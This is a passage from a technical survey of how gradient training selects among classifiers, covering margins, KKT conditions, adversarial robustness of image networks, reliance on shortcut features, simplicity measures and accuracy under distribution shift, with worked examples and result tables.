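An L2 penalty shrinks the leftover weights towards zero. These weights get no gradient from the loss, so each step with step size η and penalty coefficient λ multiplies them by 1 − ηλ. After T steps, the upper bound on the gradient in unused directions has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, shrinking the bound to one fortieth takes about 74,000 steps. Starting with smaller weights has the same effect without the extra training. If the initial standard deviation is of order 1/d instead of 1/√d, the gradient in unused directions is at most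 1/√d, and a change in those directions would have to be about as long as the input to matter.

The experiments with an L2 penalty are very small. Melamed and colleagues trained networks on 7 points along a line in the plane and on 25 points in a plane in three-dimensional space. In both cases, the penalty and smaller initial weights each pushed the boundary farther from the data in the unused direction. They saw similar effects in some deeper networks.

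They also ran tests on larger data to measure the effect of the initial weights. They trained three-layer networks on random points in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and on handwritten digits reduced to their 32 main directions, then attacked 200 randomly chosen points. Dividing the initial first-layer weights by a larger factor increased the distance to the boundary for attacks in unused directions and for unrestricted attacks, but hardly changed it for attacks within the subspace.

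An L2 penalty should therefore help by removing sensitivity to directions that the data never use, but the KKT theorems give no reason to expect it to fix the other source of weakness, which is that neurons average clusters. Real images also don't lie exactly in a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance, but the others account for the remaining 10%, so the loss gives some gradient in those directions too.

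### A robust limit that training approaches slowly

In some cases the network with the maximum margin is also the most robust one possible. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a very simple case, with a single training point at −1 with label −1, another at +1 with label +1, and the two-neuron network

max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

Once gradient flow on the exponential loss has classified both points correctly, with an average loss below ½, it provably converges in direction to w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = ½ and w₂ = −½. The boundary is then at 0, a distance of 1 from both points, which is the best possible.

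Gradient descent has the same limit but approaches it extremely slowly. For almost every starting point with an average loss below ½, and any fixed step size up to ½, the gap between the actual distance and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

The slowness comes from an imbalance that training never removes. Eventually, each neuron responds to only one of the two points. Every update then adds the same amount to w₁ and b₁, so w₁ − b₁ stays fixed. For the same reason, so does w₂ + b₂. The boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator tends to half the sum of the two fixed quantities, which is almost never zero, while the denominator grows only like ln t.

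For example, suppose training starts with w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.4 and both biases at zero. If the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, the equations can be solved exactly:

| Step size × number of steps | Position of the boundary | Distance to the nearer point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| about 10⁵¹ | 0.01 | 0.99 |

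The network starts with the best possible boundary because both biases are zero. Training quickly moves the boundary away because the second neuron's point has the smaller margin and therefore the larger gradient. Training then takes an extremely long time to bring the boundary back. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove a lower bound on this time for a range of starting weights that includes these, and standard random initialisation falls in that range with a fixed positive probability.

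In 2,368 of 10,000 trials with random starting weights, the network learned to classify both points. In theory, the numerator tends to at least 1 in about 10% of these successful runs, and the simulations matched this. In those runs, coming within 0.01 of the best distance requires a denominator of about 100.

Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because the same two-neuron dynamics can arise inside them. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it. The reduction in robustness in their example is also modest, since the boundary stays at least about 0.81 from both points. By comparison, averaging 100 clusters reduces the distance from 0.71 to 0.10, and further training doesn't restore it.

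Dividing each step by the training loss speeds up convergence in linear models, but Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that it may not be safe in a ReLU network. A very large step can switch a neuron off on every training example, and the neuron then never recovers.

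## How can the selected solution be measured other than by accuracy?

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy, even under a distribution shift, and still compute different functions. On the two-point training set, the weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.2) both classify everything correctly, and they still do when the shortcut flips from 3 to −3. If the shortcut changes to −6, the margin of (1, 0.2) on the positive example becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the prediction is wrong. Testing only with the flipped shortcut wouldn't reveal that (1, 0.2) uses it.

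Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes when that accuracy is below 100%. If each is right on 80% of a two-class test set, they can disagree on up to 40% of the examples. A method's ranking can also depend on the benchmark. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one shortcut benchmark performed poorly on another. They suggest choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

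### Margins and optimality

The normalised margin is the smallest training margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the weights and L is the power that keeps the ratio unchanged when all the weights are rescaled. With more than two classes, an example's margin is the score of its true class minus the highest other score. Tracking the normalised margin after training accuracy reaches 100% shows whether further training is still increasing it.

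The normalised margin depends on how the weights are balanced between layers. Suppose a two-layer network has a smallest margin of 1, and its layers have norms of 8 and 0.5. Dividing the margin by the sum of the squared norms gives a normalised margin of 1/64.25 ≈ 0.016. Rescaling both layers to a norm of 2 leaves the function unchanged but raises the normalised margin to 1/8. Lyu and Li suggest dividing by the product of the layers' norms instead, which gives 1/4 in both cases. This doesn't help with weights that feed into a normalisation layer, because rescaling them changes the product but not the function.

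The norm used to normalise the margin should also match the optimiser. Gronich and Vardi define the normalised margin for any norm, which lets them use the L-infinity norm for Adam. On the two-point set, the L2-normalised margin is 3.16 for (0.1, 0.3) and 2.83 for (1/4, 1/4). The L-infinity norm reverses the order, giving 3.33 and 4.00. A network trained with Adam can therefore appear not to maximise its margin because the margin was measured in the wrong norm.

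A single mislabelled image can determine the smallest margin, so it helps to look at the margins of all the training examples. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) cites earlier work in which the full distribution of margins predicted performance better than the minimum did. But a group that makes up 1% of the data has little effect on most summaries of the distribution. If the groups are known, one can compare their average margins directly.

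The margin gap between majority and minority groups must be measured on new examples, because memorisation can hide it in the training data. In the earlier example with a scratch of size 10, the gap is zero on the training data but 1.74 on new examples without the scratch.

For a linear model, one can also solve the maximum-margin problem and measure the angle between its solution and the trained weights. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a similar test for networks, which checks whether the final layer turns towards the maximum-margin classifier on its input features after training error reaches zero. The features can keep changing during training, so the target direction may move too. Lyu and Li's theory gives a version for the whole network, in which the limiting weights point in the maximum-margin direction for a linear classifier that represents each example by the gradient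 of the network's output with respect to the weights.

A small angle between two weight vectors doesn't guarantee similar predictions. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.03) are 1.7 degrees apart, but they classify the input (1, −50) differently.

The KKT conditions give a more general test of optimality. First, rescale the weights so that the smallest training margin is 1. Then look for non-negative coefficients λᵢ, one per example, that make both of these quantities small:

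- ‖θ − Σλᵢ∇mᵢ(θ)‖, where mᵢ is the margin of example i and ∇mᵢ is its gradient with respect to the weights
- λᵢ·|mᵢ(θ) − 1|, for every example.

Both quantities are zero at a KKT point. On the two-point set, both are zero for (0.1, 0.3), while the smallest possible value of the first for (1, 0) is 0.95. The KKT conditions also depend on the norm. For sign descent's solution, (1/4, 1/4), the first quantity is 0.16 in the L2 version and zero in the L-infinity version.

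*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends these conditions to networks that are only approximately homogeneous, and bounds both residuals during training. Its bound on the second residual is proportional to the number of examples divided by the smallest margin. With 50,000 examples, this bound guarantees little unless the smallest margin is very large or the other factors are very small. It is therefore better to measure the residuals than to assume they are small. Even a residual of zero doesn't show that the margin is the largest possible or that the network uses the stable feature.

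Another popular measure is flatness, which describes how little the training loss curves around the solution. It is usually the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, with smaller values meaning flatter. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, show why flatness can be misleading for zero-loss solutions. For n equally spaced inputs with any labels, even random ones, they construct a network that gives every example the same margin γ. The largest eigenvalue is at most of order

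(n²γ + 1)·e^(−γ).

For 100 examples, this expression is about 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.00000003 at γ = 30, although the network makes essentially the same predictions. With the logistic loss, a solution can therefore look flat just because its outputs are large. However, Qiao and Wang prove that, under further assumptions, flat solutions generalise well on the range of inputs where their predictions remain uncertain.

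### Distance to the boundary

The exact distance from an input to a network's decision boundary is usually too hard to compute, so researchers bound it from above and below. If an attack changes the prediction with a perturbation of length 1.2, the distance is at most 1.2. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below some size can change the prediction, so the distance is at least that size.

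The simplest robustness certificate divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input moves. Lyu and Li point out that the normalised margin is itself a lower bound on the L2 distance to the decision boundary for fully connected ReLU networks. They also found that L2 robustness on training and test images improved noticeably when they trained for longer.

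These certificates can be very loose, because multiplying the largest stretch of each layer assumes every layer stretches the same signal. If this overstates the true stretch by a factor of 1.5 per layer, the certified distance for a ten-layer network is too low by a factor of about 58. A low certified distance is therefore weak evidence that a network is easy to fool.

Local sensitivity is the length of the output's gradient with respect to the input. Dividing the margin by local sensitivity estimates the input's distance to the decision boundary. This estimate is exact for a linear classifier, but for a network it can be too high or too low. For example, tanh(100x) has its boundary at x = 0. At x = 1, the function is so flat that its gradient rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic, so the estimated distance is infinite, while the true distance is 1.

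The same flatness can defeat an attack that follows the gradient. A failed attack shows only that this attack didn't find a successful perturbation, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Random noise is especially weak in high dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, a random perturbation typically has to be around 100 times as long as the most effective one to change a linear classifier's score by the same amount.

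The difference between attacks can be large even when they have the same budget. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested image networks from CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions, after further training on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.03:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
| --- | --- | --- |
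| None | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| BIM, several gradient steps | 88.3% | 90.3% |
| FGSM, one gradient step | 53.9% | 56.0% |
| PGD, several gradient steps | 41.2% | 33.9% |
| MI-FGSM, several steps with momentum | 27.5% | 29.5% |

The MI-FGSM result shows that the ResNet-50 is robust on at most 27.5% of images, whereas BIM alone would have suggested 88%. The true figure could be lower still, because an image counts as robust only if no allowed perturbation causes a misclassification. The choice of attack also changes which network looks better, since the ResNet-50 does better only under PGD. BIM and PGD work in much the same way, so the gap between their results may come from their settings, which the researchers left at the defaults apart from the budget.

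### Reliance on a feature

The most direct way to measure reliance on the shortcut is to change only the shortcut and record how much the output changes. On the positive example, flipping the shortcut lowers the score of (0.1, 0.3) by 1.8 and leaves the score of (1, 0) unchanged. It lowers the score of (1, 0.2) by 1.2, which shows that this solution relies on the shortcut even though its prediction is still correct.

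Shah and colleagues used a variant that takes less work, called permutation importance, which shuffles a feature among the test examples. It can understate how much a classifier relies on the feature, because many examples receive the value they already had. Suppose a classifier uses only a two-valued shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and the classes are the same size. Shuffling the shortcut lowers accuracy to 50%, compared with 10% for flipping it. Marty and colleagues used shuffling together with test sets in which only one feature predicts the label.

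These tests can miss a redundant shortcut. A network that recognises a beach from either the sand or the sea may lose little accuracy when only one of them changes. The tests also require someone to know what the shortcut is and to edit it without leaving visible traces, which the network could respond to instead.

For a linear classifier, we can also calculate the share of the margin that comes from the shortcut. A feature's share can be negative or above 100%. With weights (4, −1), 400% of the margin comes from the stable feature and −300% from the shortcut. In a network, we may not be able to divide the output meaningfully between features. If the output is x₁x₂, setting either input to zero makes the output zero, so we could attribute the full margin to either feature.

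Comparing several training runs can reveal rules that nobody thought to test for. Li and colleagues compared their transformers' outputs on the bracket strings for which counting and nesting rules give different answers. They found the two expected clusters and a third, made up of models that used only the first symbol. The models in the third cluster gave nearly identical answers.

Agreement between runs shows that training is consistent but not that the selected rule is good. On the two-point set, for example, all runs of gradient descent from zero agree, and all fail when the shortcut flips.

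Li and colleagues could also predict a model's rule from its internal behaviour on ordinary strings. In some models, an attention head (a component that selects which symbols to read) distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all others. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings. A similar pattern held for 79 language models that turned statements into questions.

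These heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues disabled them and found that some types had been pushing models away from the nesting rule. An internal pattern can therefore be a useful predictor across many models without explaining how any of them works.

### Simplicity

The path norm measures the size of a network's weights regardless of how they are balanced between neighbouring layers. Each path from an input to an output contributes the square of the product of its weights, and the path norm is the square root of the sum of these contributions. Running the network once with squared weights and every input set to 1 computes the sum. In a network with one input and one hidden neuron, weights of 8 and 0.5 give the same path norm as weights of 2 and 2, because both pairs multiply to 4. For a linear classifier, the path norm is the ordinary L2 norm, so it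 depends on the units of the inputs.

The stable rank of a weight matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It counts the directions that a layer transmits, giving little weight to those with small singular values. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.1 has a rank of 100 but a stable rank of only 1.99. The directions with small singular values can still matter if the inputs vary strongly along them. A high stable rank also doesn't mean that the network uses many features, since the "lazy" networks of Morwani and colleagues had high-rank weights but depended on only a few input directions.

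The description lengths that Marty and colleagues estimated come from a procedure called sequential coding. The learner trains on the first i − 1 labels and assigns a probability pᵢ to label i. If p_N is the predictor trained on the full dataset, the description length of that predictor is approximately

Σ [log₂ p_N(yᵢ|xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ|xᵢ)] bits.

This is the number of extra bits spent on the labels before the learner had finished learning. Retraining for every label would take too long, so the researchers retrain only at certain dataset sizes, which grow exponentially, and use each predictor for the whole of the next block. Suppose the final predictor needs 0.05 bits per label:

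| Labels | Bits per label | Extra bits in the block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 95 |
| 101–200 | 0.6 | 55 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 50 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 20 |

The description length is then 220 bits. Using blocks tends to overestimate it, because the predictor doesn't learn from earlier labels in the same block. Stopping before the learner converges tends to underestimate it, because the final predictor is then too weak a baseline. This length measures how quickly a procedure learns a task, so it can't show which of the available features a particular trained network uses.

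Chang and colleagues propose measuring simplicity by frequency. Low frequencies in an image are gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies are fine detail. An earlier measure was the total change in the network's output as one image is blended into another in small steps, but a simple function with large outputs can change as much as a complex function with small ones.

The new measure blends one frequency band at a time and leaves the others unchanged. Sensitivity to that band is the total change in output divided by the size of the change in the image. The final score is the sensitivity to low frequencies divided by the sensitivity to high frequencies, so multiplying all the network's outputs by a constant does not change it. A higher score means a stronger simplicity bias.

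To vary this bias in ResNets, the researchers replaced each ReLU with a function that equals the ordinary ReLU at β = 1 and becomes smoother as β decreases. Lowering β from 1 to 0.6 in the ResNet-50 raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, while the earlier measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. The ratio also rose overall in the ResNet-101, but it dipped at β = 0.8, which the researchers say may be due to a numerical problem.

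### Which tasks benefit from more simplicity?

Chang and colleagues found that the answer depends on the test. These are the results for the ResNet-50 after training on CIFAR-10:

| | β = 1 | β = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio of low- to high-frequency sensitivity | 1.59 | 2.39 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of the same kind | 90.2% | 92.3% |
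| Average accuracy under nine corruptions, such as noise and blur | 79.7% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy under PGD attack | 41.2% | 26.6% |
| Accuracy under MI-FGSM attack | 27.5% | 17.7% |

Simpler solutions were slightly more accurate on new images but much less accurate under attack. Accuracy on corrupted images was highest at an intermediate setting, reaching 81.3% at β = 0.8. Vision transformers showed a similar trade-off when the researchers varied their simplicity by rescaling the normalisation layers. Accuracy under PGD was 17.3% for the simplest version and 32.5% for the most complex.

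A smoother activation function might also give attacks more useful gradients, which would make them stronger without moving the boundary. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the ResNet-50's accuracy also fell from 15.6% to 3.6% at β = 0.7 under Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels and doesn't use gradients. At intermediate settings, though, the results under Pixle followed no clear trend.

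The evidence for a benefit under shift is weaker than the evidence for harm under attack. On iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs whose shifted test images come from new cameras, both ResNets had their best average score at β = 0.9. But this average includes ordinary test images, and on the shifted images alone, the ResNet-50's score fell from 27.4 to 27.0. The vision transformer had its best average when it was slightly less simple than the original model.

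The pretrained ResNets were also tested on eight datasets without further training. The best β improved accuracy in 12 of the 16 cases, by up to 5.4 points. Small gains are weak evidence that changing β helps, because the options included β = 1, the original network, so the best setting could never do worse than the original.

The ranking of networks by this ratio can change unexpectedly during training. Before training on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-101 had a slightly higher average ratio than the ResNet-50, but afterwards its ratio was about a third of the ResNet-50's (0.57 compared with 1.59). Comparisons of the ratio are safest within the same architecture and dataset.

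### Four measures on the two-point example

Four of the measures give these values for the zero-loss solutions (0.1, 0.3) and (1, 0):

| Measure | (0.1, 0.3) | (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angle to the maximum-margin direction | 0° | 72° |
| L2 distance to the boundary | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| Share of the margin from the shortcut | 90% | 0% |
| Path norm | 0.32 | 1.00 |

Angle, distance and path norm all favour (0.1, 0.3), but they aren't independent evidence, because when a linear classifier's smallest margin is 1, its distance to the boundary is one divided by its path norm, and the angle depends on the same number. Only the share of the margin shows that (0.1, 0.3) will fail when the shortcut flips.

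The share is also the only one of the four measures that doesn't depend on units. After the earlier conversion from square feet to square yards, which changes the shortcut from 3 to 1/3, the weights (0.1, 2.7) compute the same function that (0.1, 0.3) did before. The function's path norm rises from 0.32 to 2.70, its distance to the boundary falls from 3.16 to 0.37, and its angle to the new maximum-margin direction is 69 degrees. For (1, 0), the path norm and distance stay the same and the angle falls to 18 degrees. (1, 0) now scores better on all three measures, although neither function has changed.

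### Do these measures predict performance?

Researchers have mostly tested such measures on data from the training distribution. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained over 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and compared more than 40 measures. Some measures were promising, and others unexpectedly failed.

A measure can look reliable on average and still always be wrong about one kind of change. If it is always wrong about changes in batch size, for example, it will mislead anyone choosing a batch size. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures for such failures, using 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one type of comparison. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the comparison types on a dataset of house numbers,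 but none was reliable across both that dataset and CIFAR-10.

Zhang and Louis continued this work in 2025 by changing one training setting at a time. They trained a ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and measured its path norm at different training set sizes:

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm with little data | As the training set grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | about 100,000 | falls steadily |
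| Adam, 0.01 | about 0.1 | both falls and rises |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error barely differed between the three. Dividing the path norm by the margin didn't remove the problem. After the network had fitted all the training data, the path norm slowly fell with SGD but kept rising with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01.

Zhang and Louis call such measures fragile because they change when performance doesn't. This doesn't always count against a measure, since different optimisers may select different functions that have the same test error. But Zhang and Louis also prove that, in networks whose output doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, two training schedules produce the same predictor at every step, although one has an exponentially growing learning rate. Measures based on the size of the weights can still differ by orders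 of magnitude between the two runs.

The measure that performed best in these tests is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, and doesn't use the trained weights. It correctly ranked three image datasets by difficulty and followed the fall in test error as the training set grew. A widely used PAC-Bayes bound based on the trained weights gave almost the same values for all three datasets. However, the random-weights measure is the same for every optimiser, so it can't show which solution a particular optimiser selected.

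### Accuracy under shift compared with the expected level

A model that does better under a shift may simply be a better model overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) separates the two effects by fitting a curve to standard models, which gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from a given ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is

actual shifted accuracy − expected shifted accuracy.

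The paper adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change a method produces in shifted accuracy. Both measures are necessary because a method can have positive effective robustness and still lower shifted accuracy. Suppose a method lowers ordinary accuracy from 80% to 70% and shifted accuracy from 60% to 55%, and standard models with 70% ordinary accuracy usually get 48% under the shift. The method's effective robustness is +7 points, but its relative robustness is −5 points, so the original model is still the better choice. Among the 204 models in the 2020 test, few had positive values of both measures, and none had large values of both.

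The same comparison helps interpret the CIFAR-10.1 gain in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 rose from 90.2% to 92.3% as ordinary accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.7%. If the log-odds of both accuracies rise equally, the ordinary improvement alone predicts about 91.8% on CIFAR-10.1. That leaves about half a point, or 10 images in a test set of 2,000, that a special effect of simplicity on robustness to shift might explain.

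Expected-accuracy baselines are useful because ordinary and shifted accuracy are often strongly correlated. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found this correlation on several kinds of images, including everyday objects, satellite pictures and wildlife, and across architectures, training settings, dataset sizes and training times. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for a medical dataset of tissue images.

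Later work found that the relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy can break down when networks fit noisy labels exactly. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured digits with some wrong labels, then tested them on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and digit. Higher ordinary accuracy no longer went with higher shifted accuracy. Removing the label noise, or stopping training before the models had fitted it, restored the usual relationship. The same breakdown occurred on satellite images.

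A baseline is also of little use when all the models have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, as Li and colleagues' transformers did, because ordinary accuracy then gives almost no information about which rule a model has learned.
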